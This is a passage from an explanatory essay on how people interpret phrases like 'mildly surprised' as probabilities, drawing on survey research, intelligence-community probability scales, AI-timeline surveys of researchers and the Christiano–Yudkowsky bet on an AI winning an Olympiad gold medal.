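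Uncertainty phrases also direct attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. Karl Halvor Teigen, who ran the experiment about Erik's race, reviewed decades of work on this in a lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025). In one experiment, forecaster A said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and forecaster B said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought B meant the higher probability. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right, and two-thirds chose A. A got more credit despite seeming to give the event a lower probability, because "possible" directs attention to the event happening.

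Direction can also change decisions. People will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain". In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote this expected readers to understand "not too good", but "a fair chance" points towards success whatever number the writer has in mind, and Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

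### Phrases about surprise

Teigen finds a phrase's direction by asking people to continue a sentence after "because". People continue "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons for a rise, and "It is not quite certain..." with reasons against one.

"I would be surprised if the laundry robot arrived by the end of 2032, because..." naturally continues with an obstacle, such as the difficulty of folding sheets. "I would not be surprised if it arrived by then, because..." continues with a sign of progress, such as a good prototype. The first phrase therefore draws attention to reasons against arrival, and the second to reasons for it, despite containing the word "not". Adding "mildly" to the first raises the probability it conveys, but an obstacle is still the more natural ending.

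Two forecasters who both give the robot a 20% chance could therefore leave opposite impressions. An investor might back the project after hearing "I would not be surprised" and drop it after hearing "I would be mildly surprised". According to *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), people also think an event more probable after hearing two phrases that point towards it than after hearing one, even when both phrases convey low probabilities. Three experts who "would not be surprised" by the robot might each mean 20% but together sound as though they expect it. Nobody appears to have tested the surprise phrases directly, so these examples are extrapolated from findings on similar phrases.

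No survey or official table appears to give a number for "mildly surprised". Surprise does not appear in any of Wark's 41 expressions or Kucharski's 19, and Risinger's scale for jurors ranks "mildly surprised" but gives it no percentage. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors identify patients who may need end-of-life care by asking themselves the "Surprise Question": "Would I be surprised if this patient died within 12 months?"

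In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 250 general practitioners in six European countries. Nearly all of them read 20 descriptions of imaginary patients. For each patient, the doctors answered the Surprise Question yes or no, then estimated the probability of death within a year. White and colleagues calculated each doctor's threshold, the probability above which the doctor always answered "not surprised".

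The average threshold was 49.8%, but a quarter of the doctors had thresholds of 30% or lower, and another quarter 65% or higher. The median was 40% in the UK and 35% in the Netherlands. More than half the doctors were also inconsistent, switching back and forth between "surprised" and "not surprised" as the probability rose, starting at about 33% on average. So a doctor may well say that a death wouldn't surprise her while thinking that the patient will probably live.

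"Not surprised" means only that an event's probability is high enough to avoid surprise. For many people that level is below 50%, so they can consistently say that an event wouldn't surprise them and that it probably won't happen. For example, a person rolling a die wouldn't be surprised by a four, although its probability is only about 17%. The phrase therefore gives at most a lower limit on the probability, and that limit differs from person to person.

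Outcomes for real patients also show how much the base rate matters. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, a review of 56 studies, reports that 40% of patients whose death would not have surprised clinicians died within the period in question, compared with about 11% of those whose death would have surprised them. *The utility of the surprise question*, a review of 59 studies, estimates how these shares would change if more or fewer patients died but clinicians were equally good at distinguishing those who would die from those who would live. The table shows its estimates, except for the 48%, which follows from its figures for the accuracy of the answers.

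| Share of all patients who die | Share who die after "not surprised" | Share who die after "surprised" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 2% |
| 25% | 48% | 11% |

These shares show how often patients died, not what the doctors believed, but they give a listener a reason to ask about the base rate before choosing a number. "I would not be surprised" should suggest a lower probability for types of technology that rarely arrive on time than for types that often do.

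If "mildly surprised" covers the probabilities just below a person's threshold, it would start just under 50% for the average doctor and just under 30% for many others. All three readings of the laundry forecaster's sentence (35%, 20% and 10%) remain possible. White and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell from their results where mild surprise ends and stronger surprise begins.

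### Official tables

Governments have returned to Kent's idea of defining the words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence reports, assigns a percentage range to each of seven phrases. British intelligence analysts use a similar "probability yardstick". *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of Kucharski's quiz by the AI model Claude, lists the British ranges. The table compares both sets of ranges with the public's answers to the quiz.

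| Phrase | US band | UK band | Quiz median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 0–5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Realistic possibility | none | 40–50% | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 45–55% | none | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90% | 75–95% |
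| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–100% | 95% | 90–99% |

The quiz medians for "highly unlikely", "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" fall outside the British bands. The bands also have gaps between them, so a forecaster who thinks the robot has a 22% chance has no phrase for it.

Nobody has shown that "mildly surprised" means the same as "unlikely". If it did, the American band would include both 20% and 35%, the British band would include only 35%, and most quiz participants would choose a lower number.

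Publishing a scale for uncertainty phrases doesn't ensure that people use it. *Perception of Probability Words* describes a survey of NATO officers who knew Kent's scale but evidently didn't follow it when they read his phrases.

Wintle and colleagues tested different ways of showing readers the American bands. They gave 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that each report's authors meant. The researchers then calculated how much each person's range overlapped with the official band. For example, someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% shares 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

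When people saw only the words, their interpretations overlapped with the official band by 32% on average, compared with 39% when they had a link to the full table and 40% when they had a pop-up showing the band. Only about half of the people with a link or a pop-up used it. When the band appeared in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap reached 66%. The share of best estimates inside the official band rose from 59% with words alone to 82% with brackets. People also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely", so they may disagree similarly about "I would be surprised", which also implies that the event is unlikely. A forecaster who wants to keep her phrase would do better to write "mildly surprised (about 20%)" than to link to a glossary.

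Teigen raises a more basic objection, that the tables work only for events that either happen or don't, and not for quantities. In one study, he and his colleagues showed people a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. The middle band, from $100 million to $110 million, had a 16% chance, yet 79% of people called a cost in that band "likely". Few said the same of the lowest or highest costs, though each of these groups also had a 16% chance in total. People seem to call a value likely when it is typical.

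An arrival date is also a quantity, so a forecaster might call 2035 a "likely" year for the robot because it is near the middle of her arrival distribution, even if she gives it only a 7% chance. A reader using either official table would conclude that she means at least 55%. "Can" and "possible" cause a different problem, because people often use them for extreme values. When asked how long a laptop battery "can" last, people tend to name a time that very few batteries reach. Similarly, a forecaster who says "the robot could arrive by 2029" may be giving the earliest date she can imagine.

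### What rounding costs

Some analysts avoid numbers because they think numbers imply false precision. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Friedman and colleagues quote a question from an intelligence textbook about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction" when the analyst is relying on gut feeling in both cases. If this objection is right, replacing the numbers with a few broad categories should lose nothing, and might even improve overconfident forecasts by making them less extreme.

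Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about events such as elections and missile tests. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the band it fell in. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores of the original and rounded forecasts. In the version they used, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

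Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not, and three correspond to low, medium and high confidence. The table shows how much the score worsened on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official US bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7% | 22% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
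| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10% | 55% | 142% |

Rounding made the typical score worse for every group, and it hurt the best forecasters most. This is strong evidence against the view that gut judgements about world politics contain nothing finer than "likely" and "unlikely". But rounding to the seven official bands made scores only slightly worse, even for superforecasters. That view also has more support for extreme forecasts. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the midpoints of seven equal bands, the median score improved slightly, probably because some of those forecasters had been too sure of themselves.

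The test doesn't address another worry about false precision, that readers will take a 20% based on a hunch as seriously as a 20% based on good data. It also doesn't show that such fine distinctions are meaningful in forecasts made years ahead. People made the tested forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and the organisers chose questions whose outcomes judges could settle.

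Friedman and colleagues also assumed, in effect, that readers turn each phrase into the midpoint of the correct band. Readers often don't, and this can reduce accuracy far more than the rounding does. Suppose the true probability that the robot arrives by the end of 2032 is 10%. A forecast of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Rounding it to 12.5%, the midpoint of the American "very unlikely" band, makes the expected score 0.7% worse. If the forecaster writes only "mildly surprised" and her reader takes it to mean 35%, the reader's expected score is 69% worse.

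## Surveys that ask when a milestone will arrive

A forecaster who states a percentage or a date avoids the ambiguity of "mildly surprised", but her figure still depends partly on how the question is asked. Surveys of AI researchers show how large this effect can be, because respondents randomly received different versions of the same questions.

### Asking for a probability or for a year

Survey organisers usually either name some dates and ask how likely the milestone is to arrive by each (the fixed-years form), or name some probabilities and ask for the matching dates (the fixed-probabilities form). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, gives the wording of both for human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI: "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" and "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?"

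The form of the question shouldn't matter to someone with a settled probability distribution over arrival dates. If she thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she should also answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. A random half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave the years in which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years among researchers who gave probabilities, but after 17 years among those who gave years.

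Those two figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers and then averaged. The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis also differ by a factor of two, as the table of medians shows.

| Probability that machines can do every task | Researchers who gave years | Researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | In 5 years | In 10 years |
| 50% | In 20 years | In 40 years |

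The typical probability of arrival within 20 years was 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, so the second group might call arrival by then mildly surprising.

The survey also covered single occupations. Researchers who gave probabilities typically put a 50% chance on machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. About 85% of those who gave years put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former employee of AI Impacts, the organisation behind these surveys, puts the difference between the two forms at about 20 years for the every-task milestone in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 but was still describing its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

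Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. They don't explain the effect, but one possible cause is that researchers who are asked when the probability will reach 90% are under some pressure to assume that it will. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, but others with the same doubts may have named a year anyway. In the fixed-years form, they could have entered a low probability.

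The laundry forecaster uses the fixed-years form when she asks how surprised she would be to see the robot at the end of 2032. She uses something closer to the other form when she asks by what year she would be surprised not to have one. If the survey result also holds for surprise, the first question will lead her to expect the robot later than the second will.

Outcomes can't yet show which form to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their short-term forecasts don't help much either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

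The format of the answer can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Some first read the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other participants'. In *FAQ*, a page about the survey's methods, Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something so small, because someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. She adds that she knows of only one experiment with this result. "Mildly surprised" probably covers less extreme probabilities, where the effect of the format is closer to a factor of two than a factor of a million.

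### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and another 774 when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

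*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a similar gap in the first round. The researchers' average forecast reached a 50% probability after 45 years for tasks and after 122 years for all labour. In the 2022 round, it reached 50% in 2060 for tasks and in 2164 for all labour.

In the raw answers for 2023, researchers who gave years typically put the 50% point 20 years away for the milestone covering every task and 70 years away for the one covering every occupation. Those who gave probabilities typically gave the task milestone a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and the occupation milestone a 2% chance. The typical probability of nearly the same achievement within 20 years could therefore be 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. That range is wider than the 10% to 35% range within which a reader of "mildly surprised" has to guess.

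One explanation is that researchers have no consistent view of such a distant future. The gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms supports this, but it is much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations. Inconsistency also doesn't explain why occupations got later dates in all three rounds. Different people answered the two questions, so the survey can't show that any one researcher gave inconsistent answers. The AI Impacts essay suggests putting both questions to the same people.

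Researchers may also have read the definitions differently. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for a catastrophe. In Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged forecast for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the forecast for tasks is slightly above 50%. For the assumption to explain the whole difference, researchers would have to believe there was at least a 60% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation by then. According to the AI Impacts essay, most respondents probably didn't read the wording so closely.

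Respondents may also have considered whether employers would replace people. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like a world without jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi suggests that researchers may expect humans to keep AI out of at least one occupation. If so, the forecasts imply that, for more than half a century, employers will keep paying people for work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

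Researchers may also have taken "task" to mean only mental work and "occupation" to include work with the hands, but one result counts against this. Before they answered about all occupations, they named one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The largest group, 91, named computer and mathematical jobs, and another 49 named jobs in management. These answers fit better with the idea that people think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of an occupation as including vaguer responsibilities.

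The examples before each question may also have affected the answers. Researchers who answered about occupations had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Those who answered about tasks had just considered four from a list of 39, such as folding laundry. The survey's combined forecast gave most of the 39 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and its dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than for any of them. If people took the examples as typical, "every task" would have seemed easier than "every occupation". AI Impacts could test this with its existing data by comparing researchers who happened to see harder tasks with those who saw easier ones.

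This explanation seems the most promising, partly because it can work together with the narrow reading of "task". The examples may have taught people what the word meant. The same effect would apply to a forecaster working alone. The laundry forecaster may expect the robot to arrive later just after thinking about fitted sheets than after thinking about towels.

Another set of answers from the same researchers is closer to the earlier date. In a 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report how far respondents thought their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median time to reach human level would be 19 years. But human-level performance in one area is an easier milestone than machines that can do everything.

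Researchers also disagree more than the single date 2116 suggests. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave for machines being able to do every occupation by 2080 and by 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The average of two such groups can be 50%, although hardly anyone believes that figure. Whether or not machines can do every occupation by then, the outcome would astonish many researchers.

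Adamczewski prefers to combine tasks and occupations and to use medians instead of averages, which moves the 50% point to 2073. He advises against publishing that year alone. In his summary, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and the middle half of experts' answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### A question about three scenarios

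The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves about half for "moderate".

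The Institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally presented the first figure as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

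The Institute asked the third question but reported the answers as though it had asked the first. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

Her answer to the third question depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she expects 49 of the panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The Institute scores squared errors, so her best answer is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, about 21 people or 37%. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be the more likely outcome, 13 people or 23%.

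Few panellists probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. So nobody knows how many of the answers were really probabilities of rapid progress.

After hearing from titotal, the Institute corrected its report. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the question's design. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the Institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. He said the question also separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what that panellist expects colleagues to conclude. Karger added that other evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

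The votes make scoring possible, but titotal is right that one number can't separate the two opinions. A panellist who answers 50% may think rapid progress has an even chance and expect the panel to judge it reliably, or she may expect the panel to vote at random. titotal would ask for both her own probability and her forecast of the vote.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, had a different complaint about the wording. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Bouchard objects that panellists had only three options and that even the slowest was ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. In a comment on titotal's essay, Bouchard put the chance of even this scenario below 1 in 1,000 and guessed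 that most experts would call it unlikely if they saw it on its own. It may have looked like the cautious choice because the other two scenarios were faster.

Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, and that a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism expected one around 2035. Both forecasts are for more capable machines than the slow scenario describes, so they contrast with it less than they seem to.

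The Institute asked panellists to choose the scenario that matched best, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it. The instructions also acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree with the descriptions. This answers Bouchard's charge that sceptics had no option, but a list of ambitious scenarios could still have changed what panellists thought was normal. To find out, the Institute would have to give a random half of the panel a fourth, slower scenario.

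### Whether it exists and whether people agree that it does

If people may dispute whether a milestone has arrived, a forecast about it depends on both whether the technology will exist and whether people will accept that it does. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a robot able to do a household's laundry will exist by the end of 2032. It might struggle with fitted sheets, or its maker might show it only in edited videos, so she gives a 60% chance that, if it exists, the judges of a forecasting question will accept it by the deadline. The chance that the question resolves "yes" is then 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%.

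The judges might also accept a robot that can't do the job. If she gives that a 5% chance in the 60% of cases where no adequate robot exists, it adds 3 percentage points, for a total of 27%.

Her surprise could reflect either doubt. If she pictures the machine folding shirts in somebody's home, which she considers 40% likely, she may not be surprised at all. If she pictures the judges announcing "yes", which she considers about 24% likely, she may be mildly surprised. A listener who hears "I would be mildly surprised if it arrived by 2032" can't tell which event she had in mind.

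A listener can't infer the forecaster's view of the technology from the final figure either. A forecast of 24% could come from someone who gives the robot a 27% chance of existing and a 90% chance of being accepted by the judges if it does, or from someone who puts those chances at 80% and 30%. These two people disagree sharply about robotics. Clear resolution criteria reduce doubt about the judging, though people who bet on AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad still disputed their terms.

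In their survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. Nobody had to recognize that the milestone had been reached, so laundry folding could be feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it.

The Forecasting Research Institute took the opposite approach in the spring of 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

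- It outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the results describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

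The year 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, so it can't be read directly as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers. They also include doubt about whether the panel would agree in time if AGI existed. Someone who gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and thinks the panel would agree in time in four cases out of five, must put the chance that AGI exists by then at about 50%.

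In the same survey, the Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by a standard test from the evaluation organisation METR. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The groups differed by up to nine years even though a standard test leaves much less room for argument about whether the milestone has arrived. The test also lets forecasters check their expectations early. The median expert expected AI to handle tasks of up to 3.4 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

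## Written records of forecasters who reasoned from surprise

Surveys rarely record a reaction and a probability from the same person. A few AI forecasters have published both, and some of the dates they forecast have passed. Because these forecasters are few and all used to thinking in probabilities, their records give examples of what "surprised" can mean but can't establish its usual meaning.

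### An Olympiad gold medal by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which pre-university students try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

In November 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were looking for a prediction they clearly disagreed on. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by an AI winning a gold medal in 2024. Christiano said that a win in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level", and asked Yudkowsky to express how unsurprised he was as a number. After someone mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of gold by 2025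 at about 8%, Yudkowsky doubled it and said "at least 16%".

His scenario for 2023 and 2024 was one way an AI could win gold by 2025, so it couldn't be more probable than gold by 2025. If we take his figure as 16%, he used "not surprised at all" for something he thought had at most a 16% chance. The doctors White and colleagues studied stopped being surprised, on average, at a probability of about 50%.

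Christiano first put less than 4% on an AI winning gold by the end of 2025, reacting to the general idea rather than to particular exams. He then went through ten past exams and imagined how a very impressive theorem-prover would do on each. He thought it would probably fail four, might just manage another four, and had a reasonable chance on two. He had forgotten how often four solved problems are enough for gold, and an AI would get several attempts at an easy year. He therefore raised his forecast to 8% and put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem.

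Christiano (2022) published the final predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote that people had "the right to be surprised" by gold, but that silver or bronze would not surprise him, and he put "bronze or silver" at maybe 20%. His surprise therefore seems to start between 8%, his figure for gold, and 20%. If the laundry forecaster used words as he does, her "mildly surprised" would mean a probability closer to 10% than to 35%. But he admitted that he had hardly thought about the 20%. If he meant silver or bronze as the best result, his probability of any medal was 28%.

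In a comment, he added that he "wouldn't be too surprised" if someone's AI won bronze that year and then silver or gold the next. This requires medals in both of the first two years, so it must be less probable than a medal at some point in four years, and probably much less. Maguire and colleagues found that a cause makes an ending less surprising, and a plausible sequence of events may have had the same effect on him.

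The two men also agreed in advance how much credit the winner would get. It would be the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome, which is the difference between their surprisals. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

A reader who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. An eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour would move that reader only from 50% to 52% in favour of Christiano. One commenter thought that even a win for Yudkowsky should shift the ratio of trust to only about 1.05 to 1. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man and tested their general views of AI only indirectly.

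He expected gold to change his own views more, raising his probability of transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. If he gave gold an 8% chance, then to be consistent he would lower the 25% only to about 24% if no gold came.

### What the medal settled

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental AI model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025).

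There was some doubt about whether this met the terms. Yudkowsky had predicted that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano had specified an AI built before the contest. The play-money betting site Manifold had a question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success. Months before the contest, two traders argued over whether a new model would satisfy the bet if it solved the 2024 problems without ever having seen them. One said that this would prove the capability existed, and the other pointed to the words "built before". Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest counted.

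After the announcements, two commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether OpenAI's result met the bet's standards yet. Christiano then confirmed that the question should resolve "yes". The organisers of two AI mathematics prizes were to decide the outcome of a real-money market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, where traders were still selling "yes" shares for a tenth of a cent after the gold results.

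Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, also thought the outcome wasn't clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. Under Christiano's written rule, that was problem 6 in 2025, and neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved it. He had given 8% to AI winning gold, which happened, and 4% to AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen that year.

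The medal also depended on how hard the exam was. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five solved problems were all rated easy to medium and calls the sixth "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned beforehand that medals were "a fickle metric". Christiano had raised his forecast because the year might be an easy one. If one of the five problems had been harder, he might have won the bet even with the same AI.

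We can learn very little about either man's scale from one result. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about one in twelve of the events he gives 8% will still happen. We also can't tell from the medal whether Yudkowsky should have said 16% or 90%, since 90% would have gained him 3.5 bits. Christiano had worked out in 2021 how slowly such evidence builds up. If he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12% on eight separate events, and none happened, Christiano would be ahead by only a factor of two.

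Even afterwards, people disagreed about whether the medal was surprising. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, the median predicted year for AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 in July 2024. One commenter, Cole Wyeth, called the result "obviously going to happen". Another pointed out that the Manifold market had been at about 40% just before the announcement. Wyeth replied that he had never much cared which month it happened. Others had expected gold from a specialised mathematics program and were surprised that a general language model won it. These people were reacting to different events, so their surprise can't be compared.

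The 2023 post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argues that many people have thought so little about the question that their belief can "collapse to anything" without surprising them. According to the post, if they committed to a view in advance, they would be more surprised when it turned out wrong, and so more willing to change their minds. Moore and Schatz's third study supports the claim that commitment increases surprise, because people who predicted their surprise then felt more of it.

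### Soares and Carlsmith on the years to 2070

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this far too low and published his objections, with Carlsmith's replies, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). They disagreed partly about when AI would be able to plan and carry out tasks such as scientific research better than the best humans. Soares gave about an 85% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070.

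He knew of no project that seemed about to succeed, but he "wouldn't feel all that shocked to learn that some group has reached the brink". The news might come in twenty years, ten, or two. If it came in two, he would have no right to be "indignant with reality", because he couldn't name anything that should have happened first. Image recognition and the board game Go had once been examples, but AI had since mastered both.

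Soares gave no probability for two years. If we spread his 85% over the 49 years to 2070 at a constant annual hazard, we get 3.8% a year, or 7% within two years, 18% within five and 32% within ten. On that assumption, an event with a 7% chance would not shock Soares, although Christiano thought 8% was low enough to be surprising. The two don't necessarily conflict, because "shocked" is the top step of Risinger's ladder and a person who isn't shocked may still be quite surprised.

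Carlsmith said he "just wouldn't be that shocked by 5 years", and had in mind worlds where developers got there by scaling up systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He called two years "pushing it". If the chance of arrival each year is low and constant, arrival within five years is about two and a half times as likely as arrival within two, and that difference may have been enough to change his wording. But he added that two years was especially doubtful for AI that could easily build deadly nanotechnology, so he may also have been picturing a more powerful system. Soares said he was using his own idea of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition.

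Soares's test is to ask what should have happened first. It has an advantage over simply noticing a reaction because it produces reasons that other people can dispute. The laundry forecaster might say that a robot should fold towels in an unfamiliar home before one goes on sale. If she can't think of any such step, the robot may be close, or she may not know enough about robotics. Carlsmith raised this second possibility as an objection in the case of AI. Engineers can list what a very fast interstellar spacecraft would need, such as fuel and materials, because they understand the basic physics, but he didn't trust anyone to recognise the obstacles to advanced AI even if they were there.

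He also asked whether Soares would really have named image recognition and Go in advance. Soares said that an AI's inability to make sense of what it saw had been a solid reason to think the goal was far off. He conceded that he had exaggerated a little, because he still expected some kinds of theorem-proving only "just before the end". The published summary doesn't specify which kinds, so readers can't check this expectation against later results.

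### Balancing upward and downward surprises

Soares also argued from surprise at past events. He had tried to adjust his beliefs until AI progress surprised him about as often by being fast as by being slow, and he "ended up expecting a bunch of progress". Carlsmith was broadly sympathetic.

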